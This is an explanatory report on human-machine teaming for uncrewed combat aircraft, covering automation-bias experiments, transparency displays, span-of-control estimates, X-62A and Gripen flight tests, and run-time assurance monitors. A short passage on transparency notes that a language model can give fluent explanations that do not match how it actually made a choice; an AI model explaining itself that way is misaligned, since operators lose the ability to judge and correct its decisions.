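Testers need to know what else to record when scores and ratings diverge this much. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) sets out a framework for Pentagon testers, developed at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the department. The framework distinguishes what a team is able to do, how its members interact, and what they achieve. In the paper's example, a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building, a ground robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. The team might save everyone in a test even though the drone searched in a poor order, because the survivors happened to lie close together. A tester who counted only survivors would miss the problem with the drone's search.

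Wojton and colleagues therefore want testers to measure things like the accuracy of shared information, the transfer of workload between members, and how well each member tracks the others' reliability. Some of these are easy to count in a log, but researchers need questionnaires to learn about those that exist only in people's minds.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two such questionnaires and tested them with 409 people in three studies, which used a cooperative card game, a language model and a decision-support system. In one questionnaire, people rate how cooperative a partner was during a single task, for example whether it made its intentions clear and accepted guidance. In the other, they report whether they felt part of a team, including what they contributed themselves. Both questionnaires distinguished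 better partners from worse ones. Versions also exist for human partners, so a researcher could use the same questions to compare a drone's software with a human wingman. Like the Hanabi ratings, however, the answers describe how cooperation felt, so a team with high ratings could still have failed at its task.

### Showing the operator what the machine intends

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a machine about as much as its reliability justifies. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, reviewed a decade in which the US Army Research Laboratory and its partners tried to bring this about. They distinguish misuse, which is relying too much on an unreliable machine, from disuse, which is failing to rely on a reliable one. The laboratory's main remedy was transparency, meaning that the display lets the operator see what the software intends and why. Its researchers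 defined three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of awareness:

1. what the agent is doing and plans to do
2. its reasons
3. the outcome it predicts, which may include how uncertain the prediction is

Suppose the patrol's planning software proposes to send B north. At the first level, the pilot sees only B's new route. At the second, the display also shows that A is short of fuel. At the third, it also shows that B should reach the contact in six minutes and that nobody will watch the south in the meantime. A pilot who knows that a ship is about to enter the south then has a good reason to reject the plan.

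Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels in a simulated defence of a coastal base with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, the software offered two plans and recommended the first. This recommendation was right in 63 per cent of the scenarios; in the rest, further information supported the second plan. Barnes and colleagues report that participants chose better the more levels they saw. Misuse and disuse both fell when the display included reasons, and trust ratings rose when it also included predictions. The extra information did not slow participants down or increase their workload.

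In that experiment, the third level combined predictions with their uncertainty. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up and found that displaying uncertainty improved decisions, mainly by helping people reject bad recommendations. It did not significantly raise trust ratings, so a designer who aimed only for higher ratings would have overlooked the improvement.

Experiments with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad had mixed results. In the first, showing the robot's reasons increased trust, but adding predictions with uncertainty had no further benefit. In the second, predictions helped, but uncertainty again made no difference. In a simulated convoy, short explanations reduced misuse, but unnecessary ones made performance worse. A base planner compares two plans on a screen, while a soldier or driver also has to watch the surroundings, which may be why the same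 information helps the planner but not the soldier or driver. Designers therefore have to test each display with its intended task.

These experiments are about ten years old, and their software chose among a few options that its designers had prepared. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any choice, but the explanation may not match how the system made that choice. In that case, the system would not be transparent in the Army's sense, even though it gave the operator plenty of explanation.

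### When a person makes the result worse

A person who checks a machine's output makes it more accurate only if they correct more errors than they introduce by overruling the machine when it is right. Suppose a program labels 100 contacts as friend or enemy and gets 80 right. If an operator corrects 10 of the 20 errors but also changes 12 of the 80 correct labels, the final number of correct labels is 80 + 10 − 12 = 78, which is worse than the program alone.

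If an operator gets 70 decisions right alone and 78 with a program's help, but the program gets 80 right alone, a study that compared people with and without the program would report the gain from 70 to 78 without showing that the program does better by itself. A fair comparison is between the team and whichever of the two is better alone. The transparency experiments compared displays with each other, so they show which display helps people most but not whether the team should include a person for that decision.

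Psychologists call it automation bias when the operator accepts a machine's output despite evidence against it, and algorithm aversion when the operator rejects its output despite evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The pilot would make an error of omission by ignoring a faint contact on the fighter's own radar because neither A nor B had reported it.

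A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The more accurate machine may still be the right choice. Suppose one program makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and its operator catches half of them, leaving 50. If a better program makes only 10 errors and its operator, who has nearly stopped checking, catches one, 9 remain.

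But an enemy could exploit the second operator's habits. If new decoys caused the better program to make 100 errors as well, and the operator still caught only one in ten, 90 would get through. Practice with deliberate, unannounced errors might keep operators checking. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people verify the machine's output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

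### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task involved 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Participants learned to tell the two apart by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback.

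In ten test rounds, people then had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice that the experimenters said came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. People could then keep or change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. The results fitted this expectation. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so there were few people at the upper end of the scale.

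A changed answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, though. On average, people got 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. In the experiment, this trust was misplaced, because the advice was right about half the time whatever the description said. Participants could not discover this, as they received no feedback after the practice rounds. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a description of a machine they have never used. A crew would also have its own experience of the machine's successes and failures.

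### Cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

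| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated probability of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The uncertainty range is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

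The true gap may be even larger, because a person can switch to a wrong answer only if the first answer was right, and the cadets, who were better at the task, probably started with more right answers. They also paid more attention to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it had not, but it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Comparable members of the public responded to neither difference.

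The figure of 44 per cent in the last row is a poor guide to how often officers would ignore a useful warning. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI adviser, so we should expect about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so their total seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. The measured rejection rate was almost half in both groups, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were no less averse to algorithms than the public, though they acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

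It is also uncertain why the cadets followed bad advice less often. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI probably helped. But the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots were widely familiar, while the cadets answered three years later. The cadets may also have tried harder, since the public scored close to guessing, which suggests that some people did not take much care. A better test would randomly assign cadets to receive the training before or after the experiment.

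Even then, the task would be very different from battle. The cadets were about 23 years old and not yet officers, the survey took them a median of 12 minutes, and wrong answers harmed nobody. The design also excluded errors of omission, because people always gave their own answer before they saw the advice. That order may reduce automation bias, since it makes people look for themselves first. On a real display, the machine's label often appears together with the contact.

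### What people say about trust, and what they do

The cadets and the public differed much more in how they used AI than in what they said about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public. Trust in AI also did not predict which individuals would follow wrong advice. Such a questionnaire would therefore tell an air force little about which potential operators would catch the machine's errors.

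The average also combines favourable and unfavourable attitudes. Kahn and colleagues summarised the answers to each statement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. For the statement that AI has many beneficial applications, the result was 87.7 for the cadets and 72.5 for the public. The cadets were also more worried about its dangers (36.2 against 16.2). They leaned slightly towards disagreeing that AI is more accurate than people (−6.9), while the public leaned towards agreeing (26.6). The cadets' doubts about AI's accuracy fit their behaviour in the experiment better than their enthusiasm about AI in general does.

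Earlier surveys of American military samples by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow fit this pattern. Kahn and colleagues summarise them as finding that respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views on how armed forces should use and oversee it. Such surveys can reveal which uses soldiers would resist, which matters because people can quietly switch off or ignore a system they do not accept. The surveys cannot establish how those soldiers would act under fire with a system they had used for a year.

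*Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes a paper on uncrewed wingmen by Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air power. Penney argued that the aircraft's value in combat would depend mainly on how well they team with people, and less on their weapons and sensors. She wanted operators involved early in development so that they would understand how the aircraft should behave in a fight. She also wanted assurance that pilots could keep control in a chaotic battle without becoming overloaded.

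The experiments support some of this. The Hanabi players disliked a partner they could not understand, which is a reason to involve operators early, and the base-defence studies suggest what to display. But Penney treats pilots' trust mainly as something the Air Force has to build. Judging by the studies of automation bias, pilots must also learn when not to trust an aircraft, particularly one that has performed well for months.

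### How many machines one person can supervise

Overload depends partly on numbers. Span of control is the number of machines that one person can supervise adequately at once, and a simple formula, called fan-out, gives a first estimate:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it. If each aircraft can fly for 60 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and each instruction takes 15 seconds to give, the operator can attend to 60 ÷ 15 = 4 others while the first one flies, which makes 5 aircraft in total.

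Aircraft may also have to wait for the operator's attention. If the operator needs 15 seconds to notice each request and recall what that aircraft was doing, every visit takes 30 seconds instead of 15, and the estimate falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3. Better displays could reduce this delay, which is another argument for transparency. Waiting in a queue, by contrast, does not use up the operator's time, but an aircraft circling in the queue does nothing useful.

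Both results assume that the operator never rests and that requests arrive one after another. With five aircraft, spending 15 seconds on each fills the entire 75-second cycle. If all five need attention at once because a missile battery has switched on its radar, the last one waits 60 seconds. Barnes and colleagues similarly object that neglect and interaction times are useful only when the operator's attention can follow a predictable schedule, and that combat is too volatile for this.

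The operator's other duties also reduce the number of aircraft they can supervise. A fighter pilot who needs half the time to fly has only 37.5 seconds left in each 75-second cycle, enough for two aircraft at 15 seconds each. The formula also does not account for the quality of decisions. If an operator cut interaction time from 15 seconds to 5 by approving every proposal without reading it, the estimate would rise from 5 aircraft to 13, even though the operator would not be supervising them effectively.

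The formula also treats the aircraft as independent, but members of a team depend on each other. If A and B decide between themselves which one flies north, neither has to ask the pilot, and their neglect time grows. But an instruction to A may change what B should do, so the pilot has to think about both before answering either.

Army researchers tried to increase the span of control by placing a software supervisor, RoboLeader, between the operator and the vehicles. In the convoy simulations, RoboLeader monitored the vehicles and suggested new routes when something unexpected happened. The operator supervised an uncrewed aircraft, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a crewed one while watching for threats in every direction. Operators' results varied with their experience of video games, their spatial ability and their confidence in controlling their attention, so the same span of control would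 not suit everyone.

The formula also helps to show when a software supervisor is worth having. If the supervisor handled every other request by itself, neglect time would double to about 120 seconds, and one person could supervise 120 ÷ 15 + 1 = 9 aircraft. But if the operator then needed an extra 15 seconds at each visit to check the supervisor's decisions, the estimate would be 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5, the same as without the supervisor. The operator could save that time by not checking, but would then risk automation bias.

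## Flight tests of uncrewed aircraft under a pilot's command

The number of drones one pilot can supervise depends on how long each can carry out an order without further attention. Flight tests show how well real aircraft do this. Most of the evidence on learned control comes from tests in which learned agents flew crewed jets while a pilot on board stood ready to take over, whereas command has mostly been studied by having people give orders to drones.

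### From the simulator to a real fighter

The AlphaDogfight Trials were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which went on to fly its agents in a real jet. DARPA had planned to use smaller aircraft first, but skipped them because the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School had the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft and take commands from experimental software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four developers whose agents flew it in December 2022: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

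The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights that month, including those of its own programme. The ACE agents fought computer-generated opponents at close range, while AFRL's agents fought one simulated adversary beyond visual range. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, so pilots sometimes tested both programmes within hours of each other. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations.

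According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents had learned from "billions" of simulations. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and engineers had to add one before the flights. Training does not discourage manoeuvres that would break the aircraft unless the agent loses points for them.

Shield AI, one of the four developers, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that it trained its agents against a league of increasingly capable opponents. To qualify for flight, an agent had to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 per cent of the fights it began on the attack, and be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive. The company then ran the software on real aircraft hardware before it flew. In early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively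 for a gun shot, and they recommended a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the training of the policy that flew afterwards, and the company says that precision and safety improved immediately.

In September 2023, the X-62A fought F-16s flown by human pilots. The test team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose encounters. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision.

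Officials did not publish who won. Hefron said the outcome was secret, and *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's question about it either. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely" in DARPA's comparisons of crewed and uncrewed combat, adding the qualifier "with the way they structured the test". His remark does not establish how good the agents were in the air, because it does not include the rules or the number of fights.

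The flights showed that a learned agent can fly a full-size fighter close to another aircraft under supervision, but they provided less evidence about situation assessment. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not yet combine its agents with real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. DARPA also wanted to know whether pilots would trust an agent to fight while they managed the wider battle. To find out, University of Iowa researchers fitted L-29 training jets with sensors that record a pilot's physical reactions. This method could help detect pilots who say they trust the agent but monitor it constantly.

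### Safety pilots and run-time assurance

During the ACE flights, a safety pilot on board could use a switch to disconnect the agent at any time. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use it in the dogfights. The aircraft also had an older, automatic protection that engineers had proven in the late 1990s. The Air Current explains that it monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The unused switch is therefore weaker evidence of the agent's safety than it seems, because a trip could have ended a dangerous manoeuvre before the pilot needed to act. Kohler does not give the number of trips.

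Safety trips are a basic form of run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over when a complex controller is about to leave safe limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain why engineers want it in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. In commercial aviation, a failure that could cause a catastrophe must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a neural network long enough to demonstrate that, and analysing one mathematically is very hard. A small monitor is much easier to verify, and engineers do not have to verify it again whenever they change the controller.

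The F-16's automatic ground-collision system works on the same principle, with a human pilot as the complex controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called three times for him to recover. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

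It would not be enough for a monitor to check whether the aircraft is within its limits at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. At 31 metres it obeys the rule, but if it is approaching at 50 metres per second, no turn can prevent it from breaking the rule. The monitor must therefore ask whether the aircraft still has a way out. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a monitor for the X-62A that does this as follows:

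1. The engineers write each limit as a margin that is positive on the safe side, such as the aircraft's height minus the lowest permitted height.
2. They choose a backup manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees.
3. In flight, the monitor predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now, and finds the smallest margin along the way.
4. If that margin is large, the command from the pilot or agent passes through almost unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the monitor mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre.

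The formula for the mixture is

command sent = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command

where λ (lambda) is e^(−β × margin) for positive margins, and β (beta) sets how early the monitor starts to intervene. At a margin of zero, λ is 1 and only the backup command remains.

For example, an aircraft is descending towards a floor of 18,700 feet, and the monitor predicts that the backup manoeuvre would level it off at 19,000 feet, leaving a margin of 300 feet. With β at 0.005 per foot, λ is 0.22. If the pilot asks for 0.5 g, which lets the nose drop, and the backup manoeuvre requires 2 g, the aircraft receives 0.78 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 2 = 0.83 g. When the margin is down to 100 feet, λ is 0.61 and the aircraft receives 1.41 g, so the nose rises although the pilot is still pushing it down. A safety trip would apply the pilot's full command until the last moment and then take control away completely.

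In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested the monitor in five flights with limits on g, height and position. Test pilots tried to break the limits, and the monitor passed all 14 test points. A monitor that failed 15 per cent of the time would still have about a one in ten chance of passing 14 independent tests, so this record alone could not justify relying on it. The mathematical proof adds confidence, but it applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. In the test with a limit of 4 g, the real aircraft exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because it responded to commands with a slight delay.

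The controller in these flights was also a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports using a monitor of this kind with a learned controller only in a simulation of the X-62A, where the monitor steered an aircraft flown by a neural network away from another one. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned a flight test in which a wingman controlled by a learned agent joins a crewed leader in formation. For each command in the team, they asked when it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it too early or late, or continue it too long. Their design has three layers of protection: a monitor that adjusts the agent's commands, the aircraft's safety trips, and a safety pilot.

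An uncrewed aircraft lacks the third layer, a person on board who can take over when a safety trip disconnects the software, so the backup manoeuvre has to bring the aircraft to a state in which it can remain. The monitor also can enforce only limits that its designers can express in measurable quantities. For example, it can keep a drone above a certain height but cannot detect whether the drone is following the right contact.

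### Real sensors and longer ranges

Later X-62A tests added missiles, which the dogfights had lacked. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles in simulations. They varied the simulations at random, hoping that the range would cover the real aircraft's behaviour. Aerospace America reports that at least five of the dozens of agents advanced to about six live flights, where they responded to simulated missiles. Most of their manoeuvres were familiar to the pilots, but to go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which made the crew float in their seats.

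The project's members judged that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. They did not aim to measure how many missiles the agents avoided, since some were impossible to evade. The odd left turn matters more for teamwork, because a pilot flying beside the aircraft would have expected it to turn the other way.

In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A steered towards a crewed T-38 training jet using data from an infrared pod that detected and tracked the jet. The agent therefore relied on a real sensor instead of receiving a perfect position from a computer, as the AlphaDogfight agents had. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, which relies on Lockheed Martin, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts, so we cannot calculate a success rate.

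Sweden had tested a learned agent in a front-line type of fighter the year before. The manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew Helsing's agent, Centaur, in a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025 (Saab, 2025). Helsing says it trained Centaur by reinforcement learning. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in fights beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Breaking Defense reports that in the third flight Centaur faced a real Gripen D and tracked it with sensor data. Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025) reports that a safety pilot was on standby.

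Centaur flew the aircraft and the pilot decided whether to shoot, whereas the pilot usually flies and a computer advises. But Centaur also determined when to recommend a shot, so the pilot's decision depended on the software's assessment of the situation and could have been affected by automation bias.

Accounts differ on how much Centaur did. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* describes the first two tests as simulator runs and says a pilot carried out Centaur's commands in the third. Saab describes three flights in which the aircraft gave control to Centaur. The first two may have been real flights against simulated opponents, which could explain the discrepancy. Saab and Helsing did not publish how many of the fights Centaur won.

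Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights as already routine and combat beyond visual range as DARPA's next step. AFRL's agents had flown fights beyond visual range in 2022, but only one against one and with a simulated adversary. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme is aimed at combat with several agents that each see only part of the situation, in conditions that change after training. That problem is much closer to the Dec-POMDP of planning theory than a dogfight is. A related Air Force project, VENOM, is to use operational F-16s as test aircraft, so that researchers no longer depend on the single X-62A.

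### Orders from the ground, a simulator and a cockpit

In the teaming tests, the central question is what happens between a person's order and the drone's action. It is important to know which parts of such a test were real. Test engineers call real equipment "live", a simulator with a person at the controls "virtual", and an aircraft that exists only in a computer "constructive". The main tests compare as follows:

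| Test | Who gave orders | Real | Simulated | What the drone's software decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, December 2025 | A virtual F/A-18 fighter | Two BQM-177A drones | The F/A-18 and two enemy aircraft | How to respond when enemies approached the patrol areas |
| YFQ-42A, February 2026 | An operator at a ground console | One YFQ-42A | None reported | How to carry out mission-level commands |
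| F-35 and MQ-20 | A pilot in a parked F-35 | The F-35, the tablet and one MQ-20 in flight | None reported | How to carry out tactical commands |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | The F-22's pilot in flight | Both aircraft | The combat tasks | Route, speed, height and manoeuvres |

Southern Maryland News Net reports that Navy drones normally used as targets for gunnery and missile practice flew off the coast of California under Hivemind, Shield AI's mission-autonomy software. A virtual F/A-18 ordered them to defend certain patrol areas, and they responded when simulated enemies tried to enter. A Navy official called it the service's first flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator", meaning that the operator could not see the drones. Because the fighter existed only in a simulator, the test could not show whether the drones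 would fly safely next to a real one.

The YFQ-42A, made by General Atomics, is one of two prototypes for the first group of U.S. Air Force CCAs. In *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, Taylor reports that it flew for more than four hours with software from another company, Collins Aerospace. The account comes from General Atomics, which called the flight semi-autonomous but did not list the commands. The difficulty of the test is therefore unclear, since flying a fixed pattern for four hours would be much easier than carrying out changing tasks.

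In the F-35 test, a pilot in the parked aircraft used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that stood in for a CCA. Airforce Technology reports that the drone flew for 3.5 hours and that the team also used a beyond-line-of-sight data link. The test was a good check of the tablet, the link and the drone's software, but it could not measure the workload of commanding a drone in combat because the pilot did not have to fly or watch for missiles.

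In October 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A, Anduril's prototype, from the cockpit as the two aircraft flew together over California. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) calls the test a key milestone because F-22 pilots will be the first to command the Air Force's CCAs from the air. *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (Chip.pl, 2026) explains that the pilot sent tactical commands and changed the drone's tasks during the flight. The drone's software interpreted the commands, flew the aircraft and carried out simulated combat tasks.

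According to the same article, an air force would want such drones because they could carry extra missiles and go closer to the enemy than the pilot. An F-22 holds six AMRAAM medium-range missiles internally, and each YFQ-44A is meant to carry up to four, so a pilot with two drones would have up to 14 available. But in this test one pilot commanded one drone, and the Air Force did not disclose the link's range or delay, how often the pilot had to intervene, or how the workload would grow with more drones.

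Later that month, several CCAs flew together. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports Shield AI's claims that its Hivemind software enabled them to fly in formation and carry out joint tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, and that it executed the F-22 pilot's directives in the earlier test. The formation flight is the closest of these tests to machine-to-machine teaming, but Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft took part or which types, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which relays a Defense News report.

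It also matters whether the drones coordinated among themselves, as a swarm does, or flew in positions that a planner had assigned beforehand. Testers could find out by ordering one drone home without warning and seeing whether the others adjusted.

### How an order becomes a manoeuvre

A pilot cannot tell a drone how far to bank, because that would take as much attention as flying it. The order has to leave such details to the drone. A common interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), defines how products from different companies exchange the necessary data. The Navy, the YFQ-42A and the MQ-20 tests all used it. For an order such as "patrol this area", the process is roughly as follows:

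1. The pilot selects the order and the area on a display. In the MQ-20 test, this was a tablet with software from the company Autonodyne.
2. The display software turns the selection into a command, and a data link carries it to the drone.
3. The drone's mission-autonomy software matches the command to one of its "skills", which are behaviours such as holding a patrol or returning to base. It works out a route, height and speed.
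4. The software sends these through the common interface to the flight-control system, which moves the control surfaces and sets the engine.
5. The aircraft's mission systems send data back to the software, which can adjust the route.

How much autonomy a drone needs to carry out a pilot's order depends on the task. The Aviationist (2026) lists behaviours that Anduril showed for the YFQ-44A, including take-off, landing, and patrols along pre-set waypoints. If a person has set all the waypoints for a patrol, the drone has few decisions to make, even if the pilot's order is short. Carrying out a high-level order therefore doesn't prove that the drone assesses situations or plans. A tester would have to introduce a change that the order did not mention, such as closing part of the route, and see whether the drone finds another way.

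The common interface also lets the Air Force buy the software separately from the aircraft, as the Defense Science Board had advised. Making three software products work on four aircraft might otherwise require twelve different connections, but with a common interface engineers adapt each product and each aircraft once, for a total of seven adaptations. The Air Force can also replace poor software without replacing the aircraft, and companies that don't build jets can still compete. Collins' software on a General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI's on the Navy's target drones are early examples.

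Software also changes much faster than aircraft. Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Run-time assurance makes this more realistic, because the monitor can stay the same while the mission software changes. But the monitor cannot detect whether an update has made the drone worse at its mission. Testers would have to repeat some missions after each update, and pilots would have to learn what the drone now does differently.

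Two products that share a message format may still carry out the same order differently. If ordered to defend an area, one may pursue an intruder for 50 kilometres while the other stops at the boundary. Both comply with the interface, but a pilot who is used to the first will misjudge the second. The problem will become more pressing because the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to pass control of drones to each other during operations. If the link failed during a transfer, two pilots might both believe that they were in command, or neither might. The services will need rules for this as well as a message format.

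### What the reports leave out

Nearly all these accounts come from the armed services that ran the tests or the companies that sell the products. They had good reasons to publish successes and security reasons to withhold other results. The accounts may still be accurate, and some describe difficulties, such as Shield AI's account of the agent that attacked too aggressively. But readers cannot work out from them how often the systems fail.

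Accounts differ even on simple facts. DefenseScoop gives 21 test flights for the whole ACE project up to September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began. The magazine also gives the speed in the dogfights as Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound, instead of 1,200 miles per hour. Both figures make more sense as the combined speed of two approaching aircraft than as the speed of either one. When Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024, the 310th Space Wing described the opponent as a "simulated threat", and Shield AI described it as a crewed F-16. Both descriptions may refer to the same aircraft playing the enemy, but they are not enough to confirm that the opponent was a real aircraft.

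Airforce Technology's *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming* reports an AFRL engineer's claim that a flight of the XQ-67A, a research drone, "proved" that the laboratory's autonomy architectures can "reliably process and relay combat-relevant data". One flight can prove that the system is able to do this, but to show that it is reliable, the laboratory would have to publish how many messages arrived, how late they were, and what happened when the link was poor.

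The teaming reports also seldom make clear whether the drone followed a learned policy or rules that programmers wrote. The X-62A dogfights and the Centaur flights involved learned agents. Hivemind is harder to classify, because Shield AI says it combines several techniques and uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate". If the drones in the formation test used written rules to divide their tasks, we can't learn anything from their success about the simulated teams that learned to assign roles themselves. Testers of written rules can search for situations that nobody foresaw, but testers of a learned policy should also check situations that look ordinary to people, because the policy may behave strangely there too.

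A more useful report would state how many orders the pilot gave, how many the drone carried out as intended, and how often the pilot corrected it. It would also compare the team with an alternative, such as two crewed fighters on the same mission. The Air Force could publish all of this without revealing its tactics.

### Data, numbers and collisions

The October test left open the question of workload, which worries the Air Force. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in its acquisition office, told a conference that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey described the mental load on operators as already overwhelming. Cropsey believes a pilot's decisions about where to point sensors and what to shoot must become largely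 intuitive.

Cropsey's model was the mobile phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. This is a sensible goal for routine orders. The Army's transparency experiments suggest some caution for decisions about weapons, because people chose better when the display also showed the software's reasons and predictions. A display that showed only one recommended target would be quick to use, but the pilot would have little chance of noticing a wrong recommendation. Cropsey also wanted to try such designs in simulators first, where mistakes are harmless. Designers could then compare simple and detailed displays using the same pilots and the same enemy.

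Trevithick notes that the Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs one person will manage. Earlier proposals ranged from three to eight per fighter. If pilots could give half their attention to the drones, they would have ten seconds a minute for each of three drones, but less than four for each of eight. A pilot could manage eight only by giving most orders to the group and leaving the drones to divide the work. The formation flight in October was a step towards that, but too few details have been published to judge how large a step.

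Trevithick refers to a more basic concern from the Marine Corps, which warned that keeping its own CCAs from hitting the crewed aircraft beside them is still a challenge. Run-time assurance can help, but the monitor needs the other aircraft's current position. If a drone approaches a fighter at 100 metres per second and the fighter's reported position is half a second old, the real distance may be 50 metres shorter than the monitor calculates. That error is larger than the 30-metre safety distance in Hobbs and colleagues' example. Designers can require a larger distance when reports are late, give the drone its own sensor for nearby aircraft, or make it move away when reports stop. The fighter's pilot must also know which of these the drone will do, since both aircraft could otherwise turn in the same direction to avoid each other.

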